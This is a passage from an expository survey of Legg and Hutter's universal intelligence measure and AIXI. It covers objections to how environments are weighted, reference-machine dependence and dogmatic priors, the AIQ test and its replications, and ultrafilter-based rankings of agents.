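The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. The score is the total reward an agent can expect if a tester draws an environment at random, with a probability equal to its weight. If the weights add up to less than 1, the tester sometimes draws no environment and the agent gets nothing. An agent with twice the score can expect twice the reward from such a draw, but that does not make it twice as intelligent.

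### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked whether the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that chooses every action at random ranks lowest among them, apart from any that deliberately do badly. Its score is low but not zero, because some environments reward almost any behavior.

The next agent keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and acts at random the other 10%. This lets it exploit simple regularities in many environments, so it scores higher than the random agent.

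This table doesn't help in the alternation game, in which the agent chooses "up" or "down" and observes only its reward. In cycle *k*, it earns 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, but an agent that doesn't remember its last action can't learn to do this. Legg and Hutter therefore describe a third agent, which can learn to alternate because its table also takes account of its last two actions, observations and rewards.

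Even this agent fails in the slide game, because it considers only the next reward. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4) in cycle *k*, or climb, which earns nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does and earns 2^(−k), where *k* is now the cycle in which it slides.

| Strategy | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Total for two cycles | Total if repeated for ever |
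|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, then rest | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| Climb, then slide | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

An agent that considers only the next reward compares 0.031 for resting with 0 for climbing, so it rests unless one of its random actions is to climb. A fourth agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward over the next two cycles. It compares 0.047 for resting with 0.25 for climbing, so it climbs.

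Legg and Hutter conclude that each agent generally scores higher than the one before. This is plausible, but they argue for it informally and don't prove it. A table that covers more history has more entries and takes longer to fill, so the agent with the smaller table may learn faster and earn more in a game that requires no memory. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to prove which of two more complicated agents scores higher.

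AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It treats every computable environment as one it might be in, and starts by giving each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity in bits. With each new observation, it increases the weights of the environments that made the observation likely and reduces the others. Suppose that only two environments are possible, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. If the next observation is ten times as likely in the more complex one, the odds become 4 to 10. AIXI then considers all possible future interactions and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

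AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every environment. In the game with the $10 notes, it would probably say yes in the thirteenth round and be shot. But no agent can have a higher universal intelligence score, because AIXI maximises expected reward using the same weights as the score. The score is based on an earlier ranking that Hutter designed around AIXI, so AIXI's position at the top is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence.

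AIXI's perfect score does not guarantee that it will eventually learn to do well in every environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a proof that in some environments AIXI can keep falling short of the best possible result by almost a quarter of the maximum reward, however much experience it has. They describe a different agent that, under certain assumptions, eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best result. This agent predicts how much reward each action will bring without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but never entirely stops trying random ones. This exploration gives up some reward, so the agent cannot beat AIXI's score, but it learns more reliably in the long run.

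### Deep Blue and human beings

Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence score, although it played chess better than the world champion. If the shortest program for chess has 1,000 bits, even perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. An agent that earns 0.1 more than Deep Blue in one 10-bit environment gains about 0.0001. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below the agent with the simplest table, which can learn a little about almost anything. Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, quotes them as saying that this result fits their view of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt.

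Legg and Hutter could not say where people would rank. A person should quickly work out how an extremely simple environment behaves. But much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and most computable environments are nothing like the world in which the brain evolved. Legg and Hutter thought that people might not score much higher than some machine learning programs, and that only experiments could show whether they would.

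*Universal Intelligence* also gives no score for any animal. In principle, the formula places rats, people and programs on one scale, but Legg and Hutter used it only to compare agents whose designs they could analyse.

### Objections to the weights

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score is biased towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but the paper argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Any single complex environment does have little effect on the score. However, the number of environments increases with complexity almost as fast as their individual weights decrease, so their combined weight falls much more slowly and need not be negligible.

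Another objection relies on David Wolpert's "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, if all possible problems count equally, every method does equally well on average, because it loses on some problems what it gains on others. Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply, because their formula does not count all environments equally. They are right, but the choice of weights then matters even more, since equal weights could leave all agents tied.

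*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points to a more basic assumption, that performance in very different environments can be compared and added up at all. This resembles Ryle's point about railways. Legg and Hutter's weights are less arbitrary than a regulator's, because one rule determines all of them, but someone who values different tasks need not accept that rule.

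### A score that nobody can compute

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Showing that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for a given job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may run forever, and no general method can identify which. Nobody can therefore work out the exact weights, and nobody could test an agent in infinitely many environments anyway.

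Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it has no significant regularity. No one can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run many tests and accept the sequence if it passes. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all and so counted as random. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. This is a good reason to keep an incomputable definition as an ideal, but the ideal is useful in practice only if the tests approximate it well.

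Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs to serve as environments, running the agent in each and combining the results. The later AIQ test is based on this idea. In place of K, a tester could use a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Such measures are computable, and it also seems reasonable not to call a short program simple if it takes an enormous time to run.

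José Hernández-Orallo had already used this kind of measure in the C-Test, a set of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. An easy example is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, which continues with d. The test gave intuitively reasonable results for people. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the person being tested only observes patterns and never has to act on an environment.

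*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) simplifies Legg and Hutter's formula by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a performance score from 0 to 1. This makes the score possible to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

### Lookup tables and the Chinese room

Block's lookup-table machine is also a problem for the universal intelligence score. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether an agent with a high score uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

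The problem also arises outside conversation. Because the total reward in each environment is at most 1, AIXI must collect nearly all of its expected reward within some finite number of cycles. A finite table could list AIXI's action for every possible history up to that point, and an agent following a large enough table could score as close to AIXI as one likes. Nobody could compute the entries or build such a table, but in principle an agent could earn a nearly perfect score without reasoning or learning while it runs.

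Those who think the table is not intelligent can add a requirement about how the agent works inside. David Dowe proposed extending the Turing test so that a machine must also have a compressed representation of the subject. This rules out a giant table but requires the tester to inspect the machine. Legg and Hutter's score depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it applies to systems whose inner workings are unknown. Which approach is better depends on whether "intelligence" refers to what a system can do or how it does it.

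The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese and receive sensible answers, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer could appear to understand a language without understanding it.

Legg and Hutter's reply to Searle depends on whether understanding affects behaviour. If it improves performance in some environment, the score already includes its effect, because the score covers all computable environments. If it makes no difference in any environment, they consider it irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness, creativity and emotion. This reply is consistent with their aim, but it does not refute Searle, because his argument was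 about whether the machine understands, not how well it performs.

### Whether efficiency should count

Many definitions of intelligence mention limited resources. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), compiled by Legg and Hutter, includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang goes further and defines it as the ability to adapt to an environment with *insufficient* knowledge and resources.

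Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition does not need to say so. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had plenty of resources. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat with human-level abilities. Few people would call it more intelligent than a human merely because it had a smaller brain.

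Wang answers that all intelligence tests have a time limit, whether or not the testers state it. People also don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by examining every possibility and choosing the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. Wang thinks a system needs intelligence only when it lacks a perfect procedure or the time to follow one. On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an instinct, which may work better than intelligence in a stable environment. Wang thinks Legg and Hutter's definition addresses a different problem, but does not call the definition wrong.

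The rat example is a good reason not to rank systems by efficiency alone. But the argument that resource limits are superfluous does not account for the time an agent takes to act. In Legg and Hutter's loop, the next cycle does not begin until the agent has acted, however long that takes. An agent that thinks for a year before each action gets the same score as one that takes the same actions within a second. In the real world, the slower agent would miss most of its opportunities.

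The score does reward one kind of efficiency, because an agent that needs fewer observations to learn what earns reward will usually collect more of it. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, similarly defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bennett (2025) notes that Chollet's formula resembles Legg and Hutter's and describes it as a descendant of theirs.

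Other writers take positions in between. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of his definition but would give task success a slightly larger role, partly because people judge animals and human experts by what they achieve. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Wang's definition together with Legg and Hutter's because both concern how an agent deals with its environment. A practical compromise is to report performance and resource use as separate numbers. Legg and Hutter would have little reason to object, since they consider intelligence per unit of computation an important goal for AI research, though not part of the definition.

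### Reward and the boundary of the agent

Legg and Hutter admit that placing reward in the environment is a simplification, because the universe does not provide rewards or limit their total to 1. They placed it there so that an agent could not give itself the maximum reward all the time. They compare such an agent to a person taking drugs.

Legg and Hutter suggest that a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. The limit on total reward would then be a property of the goal system and not of the universe. They kept the simpler model because it was enough for their purpose.

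A program gets the same score under both models because the agent receives the same signals either way. The difference matters more for animals and people because their goal systems are inside their bodies, so the tester does not control the signal that the formula requires.

AIXI has another problem with the boundary between agent and environment. It considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) describes ideal agents that can consider such worlds. Each agent regards itself as part of the world and predicts its own actions as well as its future observations.

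Whether an agent treats itself as part of the world can change what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are copies of the same program. An agent that considers its own choice separate from the rest of the world betrays its copy, while one that predicts its own behaviour can infer that its copy will make the same choice, and so it cooperates. In such a world, AIXI is a doubtful standard for perfect intelligence, even though it still has the highest universal intelligence score.

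### A less literal use of the score

Legg and Hutter still defend the definition but now use it more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report they co-wrote on how AI might develop beyond human level, uses the score to support the idea of a continuum of intelligence that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. The report calls this use "not literal" and does not calculate a score for any system. It uses the formula to show what happens in principle as the set of tasks used to judge systems grows.

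They also allow for a narrower set of tasks. If all computable tasks seem too many, the score could include only those of present or future interest to people. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, so another option is to give them less weight. Either change would make the score more relevant to ordinary uses of AI. But in 2007, Legg and Hutter counted it as an advantage that their definition was "in no way anthropocentric", and a score based on human interests would lose that advantage.

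Genewein and colleagues also explain how to compare AIXI with a language model. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no experience, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. A fair comparison would either give AIXI the same text first or compare it with the method used to train the model. A specialised method may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set of tasks grows to include more and more computable environments.

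An overall score can also hide uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the universal intelligence score to rise smoothly with computing power, at least for ideal algorithms. Real systems may improve greatly on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and may be far above human level on one task but below it on another.

Some researchers would remove goals from the definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the computational capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without specifying any. Researchers would then not have to decide what counts as a reward for a given system. But Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that if an agent pursues no goal, its intelligence can't be observed and has no practical consequences.

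## How the weighting of tasks changes the ranking, and the AIQ test

Suppose agent 1 earns 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B, while agent 2 earns 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. Each agent is better at one task, so their ranking depends on how much each task counts.

In Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, a task whose shortest program has n bits gets a weight of 2^-n. If the shortest program for task A has 2 bits and the shortest for task B has 4, A has a weight of 1/4 and B has a weight of 1/16.

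| Weights | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A 1/4, B 1/16 | 0.225 + 0.006 = 0.231 | 0.075 + 0.050 = 0.125 |
| A 1/16, B 1/4 | 0.056 + 0.025 = 0.081 | 0.019 + 0.200 = 0.219 |

Each agent behaves the same way in both rows, but the leader changes. Agent 1 leads whenever A's weight is more than 7/6 of B's. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so agent 1 leads if A's program is at least one bit shorter than B's, and agent 2 leads otherwise.

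A third agent that earned 0.95 in A and 0.85 in B would rank above both others whatever the weights. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent has this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments. Suppose two agents act alike until one goes left and the other goes right. Some environment reproduces everything they have seen up to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that went left and nothing to one that went right. Another environment does the opposite. Each agent therefore beats the other in some environment, so they can't be ranked without weights.

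### The programming language sets the weights

The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language, or reference machine, and there is no mathematical reason to treat any one language as the standard. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, a language built around lists. Environments that are easy to describe with lists have short Lisp programs, so they would count for more in a score based on Lisp. A score based on Prolog, a language for logical rules, would give more weight to environments that follow such rules. A designer who wanted a higher score would therefore work on lists if the score used Lisp and on logic if it used Prolog.

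The choice of language hardly matters for many purposes, but it can greatly change Legg and Hutter's weights. Suppose a 100-bit program in one language can run any program written in another. Then no object's complexity is more than 100 bits greater in the first language than in the second. A 100-bit difference is negligible when compressing a file of a billion bits. But the weights halve with each extra bit of complexity, so 100 extra bits can divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

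In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard constructed a machine that gives half the total weight to any environment the designer chooses. Legg and Hutter had cautioned that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, but thought that one could simply pick a machine. On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. A program that starts with 21 zeros runs the rest of its code as an ordinary machine would. Programs that start with at least one zero but fewer than 21 do nothing.

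This machine can run every computable environment, so it meets the formal requirements. But every environment except the chosen one needs a program at least 21 bits longer than on the ordinary machine, and their combined weight is less than a millionth. An agent's score is therefore half its reward in the chosen environment, plus less than a millionth for everything else. If that environment is chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats, Deep Blue comes within a millionth of the highest possible score, whereas its score on an ordinary machine is close to zero.

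Giving all environments equal weight would remove this kind of favouritism, but it would leave all agents tied, much as in Wolpert's theorem. Hibbard's extended version of the paper (2008) proves this for environments with a fixed, finite number of states, none of which ever recurs. Suppose that each reward is either 0 or 1. Every such environment has a twin that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state. If it then takes that action, it earns 0 in one and 1 in the other. Over all the environments, these differences cancel out and every agent averages 0.5. A useful score therefore has to favour environments in which past experience helps predict what happens next, and the test's designer has to choose which environments those are.

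Hibbard suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language designed for numerical work, with upper and lower limits on program length. The lower limit would rule out tricks like the one-bit program. Scientists describe the physical world largely with numbers, so such a language would also favour environments that resemble that world. This seems sensible for machines that will work in the physical world, but it gives up some of the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted.

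Hibbard also questioned whether short programs should count for more. Occam's razor favours short programs when an agent uses them to explain what it has seen. In an intelligence test, however, the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so perhaps they should have more weight. This can work only with a finite list of environments, because the weights on an infinite list must eventually shrink towards zero.

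*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) proposes weighting tasks by difficulty, which Legg and Hutter had decided against. A task is more difficult if performing acceptably requires a more complex strategy, which is closer to what people usually mean by a hard question. However, the complexity of a strategy also depends on the language used to describe it, so the designer still has to choose a language.

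### How to make AIXI behave badly

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score only if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine, because AIXI's starting weights depend on the machine too. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any fixed set of instructions, even a foolish one.

Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent obeys a fixed instruction, such as "always press the left button". If the agent ever disobeys, it gets zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight and the ordinary mixture a small one. They call the resulting starting weights a "dogmatic prior" because the threat of hell keeps AIXI following an arbitrary doctrine.

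Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the threatening environment, and pressing the left button earns an expected 0.05 in the ordinary mixture. If AIXI obeys, it expects 0.05, because an obedient agent gets the same rewards in either case. If it disobeys, it has a 1 in 101 chance of avoiding hell and can then earn at most 1, so it expects at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore presses the left button.

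AIXI normally corrects bad starting weights by observing what happens. Here it can't, because an obedient agent sees the same things whether or not the threat is real, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 however long it obeys. It could find out that there is no hell only by disobeying, which it won't risk unless the expected reward from obeying falls to about 0.01 or less.

The instructions could be much worse than to press one button, such as a long table of the actions of an agent that tries to get as *little* reward as possible. If the threshold for disobedience is set low enough, AIXI follows the table for as long as rewards matter. Its score on an ordinary machine can therefore be made arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score.

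Leike and Hutter get a similar result by keeping AIXI the same and changing the machine used for scoring. In one possible environment, the action AIXI takes first leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that always starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. No agent with a fixed first action scores in between, so a scale meant to show degrees of intelligence reflects almost nothing about such agents except whether they start with the same action as AIXI.

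Conversely, any agent that a computer could run can score as close to the maximum as one likes on a suitably chosen machine. Even an agent that does nothing scores almost as well as AIXI on a dogmatic machine where doing nothing is the best strategy for as long as rewards matter.

### Looking for a natural machine

These machines look contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude them. In 2010, Markus Müller imagined a process in which machines simulate one another at random, with a higher probability when the program needed for the simulation is short. The machines visited most often could count as natural if the process settled down, but Müller proved that it never does.

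Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can run each other's programs with little extra code. This excludes some strange machines, but not the dogmatic ones. With a threshold of 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. An ordinary machine needs more code to imitate a dogmatic one, but not much more if the instructions are simple, such as pressing the same button every time. This rule also requires choosing a standard machine first.

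Legg and Veness thought very powerful agents such as AIXI would do well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would help an agent that tries different things. But a dogmatic AIXI that chose its own actions during practice would keep following its instructions as long as they earned enough reward, so it would learn nothing about the alternatives.

Designers can force AIXI to explore more. Tor Lattimore described an agent that, whatever the reference machine, eventually does well on average in every computable environment. Its performance is judged against what is still possible from its current position. But it has to take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap where all the remaining options are poor, and it still counts as doing well if it does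 the best it can there.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Their proofs show that the mathematics can't rule out two *sensible* machines ranking real programs in very different orders, though they don't show that this would happen. Anyone who wants to use the score therefore has to try some machines and compare the rankings.

### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness created a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Following Legg and Hutter's suggestion, they generated random programs and used each one as an environment.

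If a computer writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, it produces any particular 2-bit program a quarter of the time and any particular 4-bit program a sixteenth of the time. Shorter programs therefore come up more often, and the tester does not have to calculate any weights. Suppose task A from the start of this section has a 2-bit program and task B has a 4-bit program. In 1,600 draws, A comes up about 400 times and B about 100. If agent 1 earns nothing in the other draws, its average is (400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 1,600 = 0.231, as before.

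This method counts every program that produces an environment, while Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the shortest. The shortest program usually contributes the most, and counting them all avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to find it. For the C-Test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

Legg and Veness wrote their environments in a tiny programming language called BF. Its eight instructions move along a tape, increase or decrease the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes two symbols. The first becomes a reward between −100 and +100, and the second is the agent's observation. In the standard version,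 each cell holds one of five symbols, which gives the agent five possible actions.

Because some programs never stop, Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single cycle. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. Legg and Veness also discarded programs that neither read input nor wrote output, and deleted pointless code, such as an increase followed immediately by a decrease.

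Legg and Veness also changed how the score treats time. A tester cannot check whether a random program will stay within Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward. Discounting later rewards would have kept the total finite, but given the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has learned the most. So they used trials of a fixed length and counted all rewards equally.

The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed. Each environment therefore has a counterpart with opposite rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected AIQ of zero. The testers could also run each program both ways to reduce the effect of luck. To compare two agents, they tested both on the same sample of programs.

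### Six agents

The agents ranged from random actions to an approximation of AIXI:

- **Random** chooses every action at random.
- **Freq** records the average reward that has followed each action and usually picks the best, but ignores what it observes.
- **Q(0)** is the basic form of Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state.
- **Q(λ)** also gives credit for a reward to actions taken several cycles earlier.
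- **HLQ(λ)** does the same but adjusts its own learning rate.
- **MC-AIXI** learns a limited model of its environment and plans by simulating a sample of possible futures, since it can't consider all of them as AIXI would.

Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow. They tried many settings for each agent and reported the best. After 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked in the order listed above, with Random at the bottom and MC-AIXI at the top.

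In shorter trials, all the scores except Random's fell, because the agents had less time to learn. MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the other agents kept their order. Its complicated model took longer to learn but eventually worked better. Legg and Veness tried and failed to modify it to do well in short trials too. MC-AIXI is a real example of the slow explorer described earlier, which overtakes a quicker agent only if the trial is long enough. Legg and Veness thought that some agents might not have reached their highest scores even after 100,000 steps.

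MC-AIXI consistently scored higher when it planned more. Letting it learn a larger model seemed to help only up to a point, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure, and a larger model might have needed longer trials.

Almost 40% of the environments had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had more than 20, so short programs did not completely dominate the test. Legg and Veness read through some of the programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols did nothing very interesting. They could not work out what many of the programs with about 30 symbols or more did.

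### What one family of machines can show

Legg and Veness made several small changes to the reference machine. They allowed 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape instead of five, gave the agent more observations, wrote the observation before the reward, and let programs run longer. Some changes made learning slower, but Legg and Veness reported qualitatively similar results each time.

This is evidence that a small change doesn't make the score meaningless. It also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Hibbard's result, that any machine would give nonsense unless its designer had rigged it to give sensible results. BF was the only language Legg and Veness tried, so they didn't choose it for giving the answers they wanted.

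However, all the variants were versions of BF, and an environment that needs a long program in one version is likely to need a long program in the others. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about languages that differ more, such as one with built-in lists, logical rules or three-dimensional space. Legg and Veness called their result "one data point" and wanted others to try more machines.

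The agents were also fairly easy to rank. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to zero, so a tester who tries enough settings and reports the best will find that Q(λ) does at least as well on any reference machine, apart from sampling error. A harder test of the method would compare agents with different strengths, like the two at the start of this section. For such agents, the ranking is most likely to depend on the machine, and there is no obvious right answer to check it against.

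### Repeating the test

Ondřej Vadinský later repeated the experiment with newly generated programs in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016). On the standard five-symbol machine, the agents' best scores gave the same ranking as in the original experiment. After 100,000 steps, Freq and the three kinds of Q-learning scored about one point lower than in the original. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original after 1,000 steps and 4.3 points lower after 100,000, with a margin of error of 1.8 points in each case. Legg and Veness had not published MC-AIXI's exact settings, so Vadinský could not tell whether the test or the agent caused these differences.

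Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI and found that the settings made a large difference to the score. After 100,000 steps, one group of poor configurations averaged about 27 points and the best large group averaged about 52. The worst group planned only one step ahead. An AIQ score therefore applies to a program with particular settings, and comparing two designs fairly requires searching for good settings for each, which takes a lot of computing.

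Vadinský also varied the machine. Giving the agents more observations made little difference, except to MC-AIXI. But changing the number of symbols, and with it the number of possible actions, changed the order of the agents, contrary to the original report. Scores generally fell as the number of actions increased, most of all for MC-AIXI, though Freq was an exception. Vadinský suspected that the agents' settings suited the five-symbol machine too closely. If so, adjusting the settings for each machine might restore the original order. But if an agent's rank depends on that adjustment, it reflects the designer's knowledge of the test as well as the agent's ability to learn.

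Despite these differences, Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, judged the test reliable on the whole, but warned that its results depend on the reference machine and that it may not be complex enough to separate the agents clearly. Some environments can't separate them at all, so Vadinský looked for programs whose rewards depend purely on chance and programs that overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol. In another review the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still considered AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical intelligence test of artificial systems.

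*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compares Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). All three reached similar top scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely when training was short. Q-learning started higher, and PPO learned faster than VPG. Vadinský and Zeman take this as a sign that the test is useful, because the results agree with earlier research on how quickly these methods learn.

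The similar top scores are less encouraging. Researchers developed neural-network methods for tasks with far too many states to list in a table, such as video games with complex images. These methods have little chance to show their advantage in an environment with five actions and a few possible observations. AIQ may therefore measure speed of learning on small problems fairly well but fail to distinguish agents that would perform very differently on large ones. Vadinský and Dvořák (2025) have since tested deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*.

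### Letting environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander tried to compare agents without adding up weighted rewards. Alexander treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The agent that wins the election counts as more intelligent.

Simple majority voting does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three environments rank three agents, X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with a finite number of voters and at least three candidates, no method of ranking the candidates can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one voter decides every result. In Alexander's election, this would mean ranking agents by their performance in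 a single environment.

With infinitely many voters, there is a way out. It uses an ultrafilter, which is a rule that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. The rule has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The empty set does not win.
2. If a set wins, it still wins when more environments join it.
3. If two sets win, the environments they have in common also form a winning set.
4. For any set, either that set wins or all the remaining environments together do.

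The third condition prevents circular results. If X beats Y in one winning set of environments and Y beats Z in another, then X beats Z in every environment that the two sets share. Those shared environments also form a winning set, so X beats Z overall. Alexander uses ultrafilters in which no environment forms a winning set by itself, so that one environment can't decide every comparison.

This method ranks agents, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, but it doesn't measure how much better one agent is than another. A lead of 10,000 in an environment counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for any environment, there is another that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large, so the size of a lead means little.

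Nobody can use the method to test real agents, either. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. And if no single environment can decide the vote, no finite set of environments can, even if one agent wins in all of them. In Legg and Hutter's score, by contrast, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the result.

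Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so someone still has to choose an ultrafilter, just as they would have to choose weights. Alexander regards this as an advantage because different ultrafilters might represent different kinds of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it gives up the single ranking that Legg and Hutter were looking for.

In return, Alexander can prove general facts about how agents compare. One is about teams of two agents, where the team acts as one member if the first observation is even and as the other if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent too.

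This can fail when a tester adds up rewards, even though it sounds obvious. Suppose even and odd environments count equally and the agents earn the following rewards.

| Agent | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team, even member | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| First team, odd member | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Second team, even member | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Second team, odd member | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

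Both members of the first team have much higher averages than their counterparts. But the first team uses each member only where that member is weaker, so the team earns 0.4 everywhere, while the second team earns 0.5. Alexander leaves open whether this can happen with Legg and Hutter's own weights.

Voting avoids this problem, but by the fourth condition, either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning set, and the votes of the others make no difference. Suppose that one agent earns the maximum reward in every even environment and nothing in the odd ones, while another does the reverse. A team that combines them earns the maximum everywhere. Legg and Hutter's score would rank the team above both agents, but Alexander's method ranks it equal to one of them.

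## Agents that ignore reward and goals that reward cannot state

A reward test assumes that the agent acts to get the reward, but some capable systems don't. A chess program that never reads its reward plays equally well whether the tester rewards wins or losses, so its score depends on whether the reward matches what it already does.

On Legg and Hutter's original measure, an agent that ignores reward still gets some by luck. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) describes a version of the measure in which this luck cancels out exactly.

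### Swapping reward and punishment

Alexander and Hutter allow rewards from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. Shifting rewards below zero can change what an agent should do, even if the gaps between rewards stay the same. A gambler has no reason to leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. Negative rewards can also leave the total undefined, as when an environment alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Alexander and Hutter therefore include only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1.

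Each agent π has a dual, written π̄, which treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. Let π(a | h) be the probability that π takes action a after the history h, and let h̄ be the same history with the sign of every reward reversed. Then

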